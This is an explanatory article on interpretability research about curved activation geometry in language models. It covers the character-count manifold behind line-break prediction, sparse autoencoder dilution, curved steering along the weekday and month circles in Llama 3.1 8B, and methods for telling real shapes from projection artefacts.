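The account also helped the researchers find a way to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested only moderately affected the line break's original probability of 0.79. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols from computer code.

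T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. The table shows the layer where a linear formula best predicts the count, how well it does so, and how much of the variation among the average activations lies in three directions.

| Model | Best layer | R² for the count | Variation in three directions | Line breaks predicted correctly |
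|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size |

The curve is clearest in models that predict line breaks well. It appears in later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku and needs fewer dimensions. Because T-Tech wrapped every text at 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is roughly 150 minus the count, so the curve could represent either quantity. T-Tech also didn't intervene on the activations, so the study reproduces the curve but not the evidence that models use it.

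### One curve spread over many features

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the character count with linear probes but made little progress. They then found it with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool whose directions are called features. Ten features responded to different ranges of character counts, such as 35 to 55, and together they closely reproduced the whole curve.

An autoencoder can divide up a curve in several ways. If features can be added but not subtracted, four features pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reproduce every point on a circle with at most two active at a time. The point at 45°, for example, is 0.71 times the first plus 0.71 times the second. If only one feature can be active at a time, the autoencoder needs a separate feature for each point. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the first case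 compact capture and the second shattering. Real language models tend to give something in between, called dilution, where many overlapping features each cover part of the curve.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tested autoencoders with 512 features on mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions. Compact capture worked best with about four features active at a time and got worse with fewer or more.

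Dilution makes single features hard to interpret. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder spreads this curve over 23 features, whose automatic labels include words beginning with "Hor" and human evolutionary history. None of the labels is about rhyme. Goodfire therefore groups features that tend to be active together and looks at the shape each group forms. It has found several curves in Llama 3.1 8B this way, though someone still has to work out what each one represents.

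### Steering along the curve

Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If a concept lies on a circle, that line cuts across the inside of the circle. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the halfway point between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight and curved steering in Llama 3.1 8B. The team, largely from Goodfire, fitted a smooth curve through the average layer-28 activations for each answer, in this case a day of the week, and moved along it in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't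 neighbours.

To quantify the difference, they fitted another curve through the model's normal output probabilities and measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. They then ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the normal curve. The last two columns of the table show how closely those activations and a straight line each match the fitted activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

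| Concept | Straying, curved steering | Straying, straight steering | Match, activations found by the search | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved steering strayed 2.8 times less on average. In the reverse test, the search started from the outputs and still found paths close to the activation curve, though the match was much weaker for age.

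The benefit of curved steering depends on how curved the concept is. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested a related method on artificial data with adjustable curvature, and its advantage over straight steering grew as the curvature increased. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts that have a known order and appear directly in the next word. They haven't tested curved steering on something like sycophancy, which has no obvious order and affects whole answers.

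### Seven spokes instead of a ring

A smooth curve through seven averages doesn't show that the points between them mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this by steering around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The model's output now changed little near each day and rapidly between days. They also found that small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28 least at the seven days, in areas that extend inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. These areas resemble the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found between prompts.

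The transitions at layer 28 may therefore be smooth because the layer is so close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the probabilities.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the gaps between days on the circle might represent the time of day, because "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times move the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model stores the time of day somewhere else.

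When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation moved along one day's spoke, 21% to 27% closer to the centre. So the gaps between spokes don't represent uncertainty either.

These results may not apply to colours or temperatures, which, unlike weekdays, vary continuously. Part of the step pattern comes from the output scores for the weekday names. Gupta and colleagues also caution that a weak response doesn't guarantee that an activation is natural.

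### Telling real shapes from apparent ones

As with planes through image classifiers, the choice of projection can create a striking pattern. The average activations for the seven days of the week lie in a space with thousands of dimensions, where any seven vectors, even random ones, are almost always linearly independent. Some two-dimensional projection therefore places them on a perfect circle in calendar order.

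PCA is less prone to this because it chooses directions by their variation, without using the names of the days. Seven points in random order around a loop have a 1 in 360 chance of being in calendar order, and for twelve months the chance is about 1 in 20 million. But a researcher who looks through many layers and pairs of directions is more likely to find a match by chance. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by checking the order in the full activation space, where the shortest loop through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order.

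Testing a shape on held-out data, meaning text not used to fit it, guards against fitting noise. Gupta and colleagues fitted the weekday plane to 16,879 excerpts from web pages and examined 32,799 others. At first the points for each day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, which averages alone would have hidden. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifts all seven days together. After they swapped each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared.

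Only an intervention can show that a model uses a shape, and its effect must be compared with that of a random change of similar size. The result applies only to the layer and token where the researchers intervened. In Llama 3.1 8B, the month circle is present at the token that names the month, but the model does the addition at a later token without the circle. An intervention can also push the model into a state that no text produces, as steering into the gaps between weekdays probably does.

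Neither kind of evidence can guarantee how a model behaves on all inputs. Researchers fit a curve to the activations from a sample of texts, and the activation for any one text can lie some distance from it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, individual estimates of the character count are typically off by about five. Interventions cover only the prompts that someone tried. The count curve looked orderly on ordinary prose, and nothing in its shape indicated that "@@" would disrupt the prediction. To rule out such failures, researchers would have to bound the activations that any text could produce and prove what the later layers do with all of them.
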